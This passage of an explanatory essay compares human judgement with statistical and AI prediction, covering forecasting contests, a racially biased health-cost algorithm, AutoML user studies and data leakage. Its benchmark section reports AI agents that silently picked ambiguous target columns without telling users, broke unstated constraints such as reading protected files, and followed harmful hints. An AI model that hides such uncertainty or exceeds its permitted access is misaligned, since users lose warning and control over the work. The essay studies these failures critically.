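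Lundberg and colleagues tried to find out which it was by conducting 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong. The main interviewer for each family did not know the predicted or actual grades. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term that counted he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually noticed, and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died.

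Both events happened after the child turned nine, so no earlier questionnaire could have recorded them. The interviews also turned up facts that a survey could have captured, such as one girl's network of friends and relatives. But the important fact differed from family to family, and the interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

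This makes it hard to fix the problem by adding columns. *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions* (2024) proposes letting people add such facts to predictions about themselves. One patient might report poor sleep, while another might describe friends who help out. Patients would not need to know how the prediction works, but the system would have to determine how far to adjust it, often with few past cases to learn from.

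The shop has an advantage over the teams in the challenge because it forecasts one night ahead instead of six years. As Yan and Rahal point out, it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections from now. By the evening, much of what will affect tomorrow's sales has already happened or been scheduled. When the manager explains a bad forecast, the shop should ask whether anyone knew the reason the evening before, since people can explain almost any miss afterwards.

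### Broken legs and the record of experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of a fact that should lead people to override a formula's prediction. Suppose a formula based on age, profession and habits gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor mentions that the professor broke a leg this morning. Any sensible person would then abandon the 90% estimate.

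The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its data may not contain one. People don't need such data, because they already know that a broken leg is likely to keep someone from going out for the evening. A broken-leg cue is therefore a rare fact, missing from the data, that is certain and has an obvious effect. A burst water main outside the shop fits this definition, unlike a feeling that customers have seemed gloomy lately.

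Meehl is better known for the opposite point. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared experts' own judgements of each case with the results of formulas that combine the facts mechanically. In one of the earliest such comparisons, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this method at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner.

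Later research mostly supported this. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites an analysis of 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinician. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed the evidence on predicting a number, such as a student's average grade, from other numbers. Weighted sums beat expert intuition even when nobody had optimized the weights, and giving every factor equal weight worked well. Somebody still has to decide which factors to include and whether each raises or lowers the prediction, but experts seem much better at that than at doing the sum in their heads.

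The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected to the whole approach because every person is different. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. That is true, but it helps an expert only if the expert can tell which differences matter and by how much. If experts could do this reliably, they should have won more of the 136 comparisons.

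Broken legs are compatible with this record, because a formula can do better on average and still be badly wrong on the rare day when something extraordinary happens. The danger is that people see broken legs too often. Suppose 10 days in 1,000 bring a real one. The manager recognises 9 of them, but also sees one on 5% of the ordinary days, which makes about 50 false alarms. For the manager's interventions to be worthwhile overall, each correct one has to save more than five times what a false alarm costs. A burst water main may well meet that standard, since without an intervention the shop would receive a full order of fresh food when no customers could get there to buy it.

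People are also no longer the only ones who can work out how a broken leg affects plans for an evening out. An AI agent that receives the note "street closed on Saturday" can lower the forecast even if the till records contain no such closure, but somebody still has to write the note.

### When the world has changed

Suppose sandwich sales vary around an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 5. A forecast that uses the two-year average is typically off by about 5. A forecast that repeats yesterday's sales is typically off by about 7, because yesterday's figure has its own random error. If the office block closes and average sales drop to 40, both forecasts are typically off by about 21 on the first day. From the second day, the error from using yesterday's figure returns to about 7, while the two-year average is still off by about 21. In general, after the first day of a change, yesterday's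 figure beats a long average if the shift is larger than the standard deviation.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can beat complex models in unstable conditions. His best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of US doctor visits that were related to flu. Google's engineers went through 50 million search queries, selected 45 variables and combined them in a formula. In the first test, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with official figures. The formula was based on data from years when flu peaked in winter, and it then missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread in summer. Google expanded the formula to about 160 variables, updated it twice more and closed the service in 2015.

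Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, with Gigerenzer among them, compared these estimates with a rule that uses a single number. It predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's official figure:

$$p_t = o_{t-1}$$

From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The official figures are later revised, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the figures as first published, for the weeks where these were available. The average error was then 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

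The rule succeeds partly because it uses last week's official count, while Google Flu Trends relied on searches, which can also rise when the news makes people curious about flu. A regression that used the same official count did about as well as the rule, and slightly better on the first-published figures, with an error of 0.24. A recent, reliable count mattered more than having no weights to estimate. The comparison therefore does not prove that a complex model using the same count would have done worse than the rule.

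A more basic objection is that no person made a forecast in this comparison. People invented the rule, but a computer can apply it, and any AutoML tool could include it among its candidates. The researchers more or less agree. Their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) calls the approach "psychological AI", meaning the use of insights about human decisions to make computers smarter. Gigerenzer's article in Behavioral Scientist, *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, describes it as a "brain algorithm". So the flu study is evidence for letting people propose simple candidates, but it didn't test whether a manager should adjust the forecast every night.

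A better example of what a person might contribute comes from marketing. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule that counts past customers as active if they have bought something within a certain number of months. Managers at an airline and a clothing company used their experience to set the limit at nine months. Their rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, compared with 27% and 25% for a statistical model fitted to the purchase records. At an online CD retailer, the rule and the model were equally accurate.

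According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, complex models do better than simple rules in stable conditions, and economists' forecasts have beaten simple rules for steady quantities such as government spending. But an automated search may not be able to detect whether conditions are stable. If a tool picks its validation days at random from the same two years as its training days, a model can score well by learning patterns that are about to disappear. In their reply, the researchers contrast this kind of test with testing on a different population, such as future cases or another region. At the shop, a manager who remembers that the street was closed for three weeks last spring can suggest those weeks as an extra test.

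Once a model is in use, the clearest sign of change is errors that fall mostly on one side. After its first update, Google Flu Trends was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Noise would have made it too low about as often as too high. The shop can watch for runs of one-sided errors automatically, but it should not react to every one. If each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the nights are independent, nine in a row will all be too high about once in 512 times. A shop with 500 products should therefore expect about one such run at any time by chance.

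Software can detect a run of low sandwich sales and retrain on recent data, but a few days of sales don't show whether the office workers are on holiday or gone for good. The manager can find out which by asking the porter.

### People against AI on future events

Gigerenzer's argument concerns simple rules, but the more common claim is that people themselves are better at judging new and unusual situations. Forecasting contests test this fairly directly, because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. When the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, they were clearly ahead of the AI systems.

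By July 2026, that lead had largely gone. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The benchmark has two types of question. Dataset questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, so they are the closer match to the shop's daily sales. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, where people might be expected to keep an edge. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too, though the margin could easily be chance.

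The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weakened by its reliance on a statistical adjustment, which is needed because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the AI systems answer newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that some superforecasters said many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with so many AI entries one would eventually beat the human score by luck. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led on market questions in spring 2026, with a Brier score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

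A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935).

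The results published on 1 December 2026 thus put the two teams about level. The best professionals may still be ahead of the best bots, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the 274 bots had far more chances to get a lucky high score. But professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test scored worse than the price they had been given. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Most forecasters would have scored better by copying the price. A shop manager who can change a good forecast likewise risks making it worse.

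These contests do not test everything a manager does. They are mostly about public events, and both sides can look up the news, so neither has the kind of private information a manager gets from a chat with the porter. We also learn little from them about forecasts that depend on a decision. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well this carries over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The shop faces a conditional question whenever it considers a price cut. For ordinary questions about public events, however, the claim that people handle uncertainty better no longer has much support.

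### When the goal is unclear

Better forecasts do not help if the shop hasn't decided what a good forecast is. Suppose following one model leaves the shop with eight sandwiches too many every day, and following another leaves it eight short. Their average error is the same size. If a sandwich costs £1 to make and sells for £3, the shop wastes £8 a day with the first model and gives up £16 in profit with the second, so the first looks better. But if the owner has also promised to halve the shop's food waste, the second may be the better choice.

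This kind of uncertainty can look like a technical problem, as when the scores improve each month but the staff keep complaining, or when two reasonable measures of error rank different models first. A vague target can also add noise. Yan and Rahal note that predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different problem from predicting when, and involves a different amount of randomness. Charles's grades were unusually hard to predict partly because the study measured a single term, and he did well in the years that followed.

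An AI agent can calculate what each option would cost and point out that two goals conflict. It can also guess the owner's preference from earlier decisions, if those were consistent. But the sales records do not show how much the promise is worth, and the owner may not have worked that out either.

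## Choosing what to predict and which constraints apply

A shop's till records sales, not demand, so a model can get a perfect validation score and still underestimate demand. If 50 customers a day each want a punnet of strawberries but the shop stocks only 40, a forecast of 40 matches the record every day, and the shop keeps ordering 40.

The same problem arises whenever a table records one quantity, $C$, and the user cares about another, $H$. If the search minimises squared error, the best model it could ever find predicts $E[C\mid X]$, the average of $C$ among cases with the same data. For those cases, the model will be wrong about $H$ by an average of

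$$E[H\mid X]-E[C\mid X]$$

A better search brings the model closer to $E[C\mid X]$ but does not change this gap. Measuring the gap requires some record of $H$.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained such a record for an algorithm widely used in US health care. Hospitals and insurers use it to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was a conventional commercial product, not the output of an AutoML tool, but AutoML tools also need a target.

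The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra care, and asked doctors to consider everyone else above the 55th percentile. Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and one aim of the extra care was to save money.

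The researchers found almost no problem when they compared the predictions with actual costs. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers then linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

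This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. Whatever the reason, an accurate forecast of costs would understate how ill Black patients were, and greater accuracy would not have corrected this.

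To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data and changed only what each one predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, among patients held back for testing:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
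|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Of the three models, the one that predicted costs was best at finding expensive patients, and the one that predicted chronic conditions was best at finding ill ones. An automated search would have optimised either target equally well, and the hospital could not have used its validation scores to decide which target to prefer.

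The paper's better-known increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation, and no retrained model achieved it. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, so the count may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The hospital also wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and these aren't necessarily the sickest. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems assume that the two groups are the same.

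Doctors made the final decision on most patients, so they could in principle have made up for the poor target. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the same number of patients by their predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%. These simulations leave out administrative and personal factors that also affected who joined, but they suggest that people could have contributed far more by questioning the target than they did by reviewing individual patients.

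The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

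Much of this work is easy to automate once somebody has thought of the alternative targets. A tool could train a model on each one and show the user which patients or products would move in or out of the selected group. The user would still have to decide which group is right.

### What AutoML users did by hand

Three interview studies from before AI agents were common show how people passed their goals and constraints to earlier tools. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people between October 2019 and March 2020 who had used AutoML at work, for purposes ranging from detecting fraud to predicting how patients respond to drugs. Four reported turning business requirements into something a model could optimise, which they did by hand. One interviewee said that businesses often think about accuracy quite differently from how standard metrics measure it, so he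 first had to agree on a definition with many colleagues.

People also narrowed the search. Some gave the tool a short list of models or limited the range of hyperparameters because a full search would have taken too long. One researcher found that the tool kept producing a very complicated pipeline for a regression problem. Restricting it to elastic net, a simple form of linear regression, worked better. Another interviewee chose the features by hand because the finished model had to run on devices with little memory.

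Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 AutoML users between May and July 2022 for *AutoML in The Wild*. One of them, a research manager at a technology company, described a supply chain problem similar to the shop's. Industry experts first had to explain to his team what a reasonable inventory level was, and the team then built that knowledge into the model's objective. He considered this the most valuable part of the work, and something AutoML could not do.

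Others improvised ways to supply context. A researcher whose speech-recognition service kept transcribing "7 to 9" as "729" asked the participants in her study to say "7 to 9 in the morning". An engineer at a finance company compared new credit scores with those of the existing model and treated a large difference as a warning. Some of Xin and colleagues' interviewees built a second model by hand for comparison. For their most important projects, several abandoned AutoML because they had to be able to justify every choice.

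Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 data scientists, analysts and managers for *Fits and Starts*. Eight were active users of AutoML, 10 were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it, so many of the answers reflect expectations more than experience. Several interviewees feared that AutoML would make it easier for people to automate bad decisions. A manager in retail wanted to restrict it to data scientists who had shown they knew what they were doing. Another manager wanted the software to explain the effect of each step and ask for confirmation before going ahead.

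These are self-reports, and none of the three studies compared the same projects with and without the extra work to measure whether it improved the results. People may also overrate the parts of a job that they do themselves. The researcher who restricted the search to elastic net told the interviewers that AutoML had at other times found models she would never have tried, which beat her usual choices. A limit that saves time in one project can therefore exclude the best model in another.

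Xin and colleagues concluded that complete automation of machine learning was neither realistic nor desirable. Their interviews show only what 16 users thought of the tools available around 2020. An agent can now write a custom objective in code, which removes one reason for doing the work by hand, but it still needs to find out what the objective is.

### Do language models find out what the user wants?

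Rahman and colleagues recommend that an agent respond to a vague request such as "analyze sales trends" with clarifying questions. It could ask which period and products to cover, what to compare them with, and whether the aim is to find areas for growth or explain a recent dip.

A conversational tool will not necessarily ask such questions. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) compared a conversational AutoML tool with writing code for a standard AutoML library. Of the 15 participants, 14 produced more accurate models with the conversational tool. But the researchers had set both tasks, classifying images and judging the sentiment of texts, so participants did not have to decide what to predict.

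Guidance may help with planning even when it is not conversational. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) gave 18 beginners, most with technical training, a tool that offers structured advice on designing a machine-learning workflow. The participants' overall designs improved, but their scores on a quiz about specific methods did not improve significantly. Everyone worked without the tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

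In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents notice that a goal is unclear. They made the target ambiguous in 51 prediction tasks. In a task about demand for rental bikes, for example, the original instructions were to predict the column "count". They renamed this column "val_1", added a plausible but wrong column called "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value". The false column had the same distribution of values as the real one, and in most tasks it was about as easy to predict.

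Five agents, running models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of these tasks, about what guessing would produce. The agents had no means of doing better, but worryingly, none of them ever mentioned the ambiguity. They delivered working models and valid prediction files, so a user would have had no warning. In a separate set of 61 tasks, the researchers removed the measure of success from the instructions, and the agents failed silently in 16% to 62% of runs.

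The researchers then let the agents ask one question of up to 50 words before modelling. Another language model, which had been given the intended target or measure, answered it. This recovered much of the lost performance, but the agents could not reliably tell when a question was necessary. They asked questions even on clear tasks when the instructions encouraged it, and went back to guessing when the instructions discouraged it.

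An important limit of the set-up is that each task had a correct answer somebody already knew, whereas a real user may not realise there is a choice of target. If an agent had asked the makers of the health algorithm which column to predict, they would presumably have said total cost. The agent would have needed to ask what the hospital would do with the scores. An answer such as "give extra care to the patients who need it most" would have given it a reason to question cost as the target.

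Constraints are even easier to miss than goals, because breaking one doesn't stop the work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each in four agent programs, on 48 general computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a folder. It compared complete instructions with versions in which one part was ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information and received no reply. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

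For example, an agent might set all the permissions correctly but read a protected file while doing so. Because the scoring included rules that the agents had never received, the drop shows how often finished work breaks a rule that the user forgot to state or stated vaguely, not that the agents disobeyed orders. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have let them finish some of the incomplete work but prevented few of the violations. None of these tasks involved AutoML, but a user could just as easily leave out a rule about which customer data a model may use.

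### What to ask before the search starts

Since agents are poor at judging when to ask, a tool could ask every user a few standard questions. Some users will find them unnecessary, but answering them takes minutes, and a search for the wrong thing can waste days.

The tool should first ask what decision the prediction will serve. The shop's owner might answer that they will use it to set tomorrow's order for each product. The target is then the next day's demand, not that day's sales. For a decision about a price cut, the tool would instead predict how much the cut would change sales.

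The intended use also determines how to test the model. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a language model to draft replies in their own style. Before training, an agent could ask whether the replies will go only to people the user already knows or also to strangers. To test replies to people the user knows, it could hold back those people's later messages. A shop that wants forecasts for new products should test the model on products that were not in the training data.

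The next thing to establish is the cost of each kind of error. For the shop's sandwiches, one left unsold costs £1, and running one short costs £2 in lost profit. If the shop orders $q$ sandwiches and demand is $D$, the cost of the error is

$$2\max(D-q,\,0)+\max(q-D,\,0)$$

One more sandwich is worth adding as long as the expected profit from selling it exceeds the expected loss from wasting it. The best order therefore has a $2/(2+1)$, or two-thirds, chance of covering all demand. If demand is roughly bell-shaped, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the best order is 62 sandwiches.

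Suppose the owner's promise to reduce waste makes each unsold sandwich feel like an extra £3 loss. The fraction becomes $2/(2+4)$, or one third, and the best order drops to 58. A model that minimises squared error would forecast 60 in both cases. Few shop owners could name the fraction, but most could say whether they would rather throw away two sandwiches or turn away one customer. A few such choices would give the tool a usable estimate of it.

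The tool also needs information about when each piece of data becomes available. The shop places its order at eight in the evening, when it has a weather forecast for the next day but not the actual temperature. If the table contains only actual temperatures, a model can look better in testing than it will be in use, which is a form of leakage. The owner or the data supplier can often say at once when a column is filled in, even if the table doesn't show it.

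Finally, the tool should ask which inputs are off limits, whether for legal reasons, for privacy or because customers would object. Such a list doesn't make up for a bad target, since the health algorithm excluded race and still disadvantaged Black patients. The list works best when it limits which data the tool can access. Several of the people Sun and colleagues interviewed kept sensitive data away from the software. One organisation in Kenya, for example, did not collect its users' names, addresses or ages. If the shop's owner does not want the forecast to use the names on loyalty cards, deleting that column before the agent starts is safer than telling the agent to ignore it.

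## Preparing data when the table leaves something out

The shop's owner can see the column of names from the loyalty cards and delete it, but a column that nobody created is much harder to notice. If the buyer's opinion of the melons never reaches the table, the search will run without it, and the validation score will not show that anything is missing. A table can also contain facts that nobody will know when the forecast is due. Software can catch some of these problems by itself, but catching others requires help from people who know where the data come from.

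### A roof that appears only in photographs

Luo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?*, built a prediction task around a missing column, using 2,000 made-up home insurance policies. The table lists each home's value, age, wall material and storm exposure, along with a credit score, and the goal is to predict the insured loss over the next year. The loss also depends on whether the roof is in good, fair or bad condition. The table leaves this out, but each policy comes with an aerial photograph of the house, made by an image generator to show the roof's condition.

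The missing column, roof condition, matters far more than the others. In the formulas that generate the losses, a house with a bad roof has $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, times as many claims as the same house with a good roof, and each claim costs $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4, times as much, so its expected loss is about 81 times as high. A 120-year-old house has an expected loss only about 3.3 times that of a new one with the same roof condition. Older houses and those in stormy areas are more likely to have a bad roof, so the table still contains weak evidence of roof condition.

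The researchers trained their models on half of the policies and tested them on the other half. Their score, the normalized Gini coefficient, is common in insurance and measures how well a model ranks the policies. To calculate it, sort the $n$ policies from the highest predicted loss to the lowest. If the first $k$ policies account for a share $s_k$ of all the losses, the raw score is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(s_k - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

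In a random order, $s_k$ would be about $k/n$. A good model puts the expensive policies near the top, so $s_k$ rises faster and $G$ is large. Dividing $G$ by its value for a perfect ranking gives a score that is 1 when the order is exactly right and about 0 when it is random.

| What the model had to work with | Normalized Gini |
|---|---|
| The table alone | 0.38 |
| The table and the photographs, which software had sorted into three groups | 0.50 |
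| The table and the roof's condition as judged by GPT-4o mini | 0.73 |
| The table and image features from CLIP | 0.77 |
| The table and the true condition of the roof | 0.83 |
| The formulas behind the losses and the true condition of the roof | 0.84 |

Even the last score falls short of 1, because claims are partly random.

All five rows come from random forests with different inputs. The paper labels the first row "agentic AI" and the next four "data scientists", but no agent or data scientist took part. The first row shows what the researchers expected an agent to do, though a real agent might have opened the photographs.

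Software can also interpret the photographs quite well. Features from CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, closed more than four fifths of the gap between the score with the table alone and the best possible score. In that row, people contributed only the decision to use the photographs. They didn't have to specify that roofs matter, because the random forest learned which of CLIP's numbers went with large losses.

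An insurer's employee could pass that on in one sentence, or a tool could find it out by trying every file in the folder. The task is harder when the folder contains no photographs. An agent might suggest photographing the shop's melons, but somebody has to know that their condition matters, decide that the pictures are worth the effort and start taking them.

### Seventeen tasks with something hidden

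The AgentDS competition used the same idea on a larger scale. Its 17 tasks included predicting the shelf life of food, hospital readmissions and insurance fraud. Luo and colleagues put some of the information that drives the outcomes into images, text, PDFs or linked data files. They then checked that a standard method using only the main table did worse than one that made good use of this extra material. From 18 to 27 October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members in total competed, and each team could make up to 100 submissions per task.

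If $n$ teams entered a task, the team in place $r$ received a score of

$$q = \frac{n+1-r}{n}$$

The winner therefore got 1 and the last team got $1/n$, while teams that skipped the task got 0. The organisers averaged each team's scores within each industry, then across the six industries.

The best team scored 0.860 and the median team 0.156. After the competition, the organisers ran three coding agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, and worked out where each would have ranked. MorphMind scored 0.510 (9th place), Claude Code 0.458 (10th) and Julius AI 0.382 (11th). Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind.

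The organisers also asked five language models to write a complete program for each task in a single attempt, without running any code. GPT-5.5 did best with 0.415, ahead of one of the three agents. It scored 0.933 on predicting shelf life but close to zero on several other tasks. The models saw the names of image and PDF files but not their contents, and the organisers switched off their step-by-step reasoning where possible. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models can use a photograph.

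In their reports, the teams described what people had contributed. For the hospital tasks, several compared patients' vital signs with the medically normal ranges and calculated how stable the readings were over time. Others added business rules for lending, such as a threshold for the number of credit inquiries. Some teams had people diagnose a problem, such as a difference between the training and test data, before asking an AI tool to write the fix. Several teams found that the elaborate features suggested by AI tools lowered their validation scores. One team started with a system of autonomous agents but dropped it because of the cost and the amount of work the prompts required.

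Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform people or AI alone, but the competition cannot establish this because no group worked without AI. The teams also reported on their own work, and nobody ran the same projects with and without the human contributions they describe.

The ranking of the agents is hard to interpret too. A team that won every task in two industries and skipped the other four would have scored 0.333, less than any of the three agents. The teams that entered a given task averaged just over 0.5 on it by definition, so a median of 0.156 suggests that the typical team skipped many tasks. The organisers compared the agents only with the teams that entered each task, so MorphMind's 0.510 means it beat roughly half of the entrants on a typical task, which makes it an average competitor.

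The ten-minute limit per task held the agents back, but the choice of model helped them, since Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, about six months after the teams had finished. Nobody has reported how the agents would do with a full day per task.

Even so, the large gap between the best team and the best agent is reasonable evidence that skilled people with AI tools and enough time can find material outside the main table and use it well.

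### Turning what people know into features

Luo and colleagues are right that clinical rules, such as the normal ranges for vital signs, cannot be inferred directly from the data. But any nursing textbook gives the normal range for a resting pulse, and language models learn from such texts. An agent that didn't use this knowledge within ten minutes might do so with a better prompt or more time.

People can also supply facts that nobody has written down. Suppose the shop sells more cakes on the last Friday of each month because a nearby factory pays its staff that day. A manager who knows this can suggest a new feature, a column that contains 1 on paydays and 0 on all other days. Software could in principle find the pattern in the dates, but two years of records contain only 24 such Fridays. If the software tests 1,000 calendar patterns that have no real effect, about 50 will look significant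 at the usual 5% level. Testing only the pattern the manager names avoids most of these false discoveries.

People cannot list everything they know on request, so some tools ask them to react to suggestions. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes 15 features per round. A statistical model estimates how much each feature would improve the prediction and how uncertain that estimate is. The method asks a person to choose between the two features with the highest plausible gains, but only if the ranges of their plausible gains overlap and the uncertainty is large enough to justify the interruption.

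For example, a payday column might improve the score by 0 to 4 points, and a rainy-weekend column by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The rainy-weekend column could be better, so asking the person may be worthwhile. If that column could only make the forecast worse, the method would not ask. It also weighs the person's answer against the earlier results, so it can still choose the feature the person did not pick.

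On 13 classification datasets, with a simple neural network making the predictions, the method without human answers reduced the remaining error by an average of 7.24% compared with the best existing method. With answers, the reduction was 8.96%. For a model based on decision trees, the reductions were 9.02% without answers and 11.23% with them. GPT-4o gave these answers in place of a person, after receiving a list of the most important columns.

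Li and colleagues then ran a study with 31 real participants, all machine-learning practitioners or graduate students, who worked on predicting whether airline passengers were satisfied. Participants who answered the method's occasional questions got better features than those who had to tell the language model what to do in every round (p = 0.011). None needed to know anything about air travel, because the researchers first showed everyone which columns mattered most. The study is therefore better evidence about how to ask people than about how much their expertise helps.

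Experts can also be wrong, and a model may follow their advice anyway. Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *AssistedDS*, gave language models hints about prediction tasks, some helpful and some deliberately harmful, such as advice to remove an important column. On made-up datasets, o4-mini failed to reject 60% of the harmful hints, and in the worst case GPT-4o mini followed all of them. Scores dropped by up to 30%. Warning the models in the prompt about the quality of the hints helped only a little. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at rejecting bad advice.

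A tool can guard against bad hints by testing each one. It trains the model with and without the suggested feature, compares the two on held-back data and keeps the feature only if it helps. This would catch most bad advice of the kind in AssistedDS, but a feature containing information from the future will pass the test easily.

### Columns that someone fills in too late

Suppose the shop's staff put reduced-price stickers on strawberries still on the shelf at four in the afternoon, and the table records the number of stickers for each day. That number predicts the day's strawberry sales very well, but the shop places its order the evening before, when the number is not yet known. Like the measured temperatures, the sticker counts cause leakage, which means that the training data contain information that will not be available at the time of prediction.

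In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used records of 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. They trained three standard models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes for that stay. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The three models scored between 0.971 and 0.976, better than published models that had used much more of each patient's record.

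The reason is that hospital staff finalise these codes after the patient has left, mainly for billing. Brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the most informative codes. A doctor who wants to know on the first day which patients are in danger has none of this information.

Those codes would make most readers suspicious, but one of the models also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death. Someone looking for suspicious column names would probably have missed it.

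The mistake is common. Of 92 much-cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict something about the current hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) included that stay's diagnosis codes, even though the documentation warns against it. Using only the codes flagged as conditions the patient already had on arrival doesn't solve the problem, because under US rules staff assign this flag after they have assigned the codes. Only someone who knows how the hospital fills in its records is likely to realise this.

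Other fields have similar trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. The total was 329 in their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, and the running list on the Princeton University page of the same name had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. We can't work out from these figures what share of all papers is affected, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for leakage. Within a single review, though, the share can be high, as in one on machine learning in law that found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

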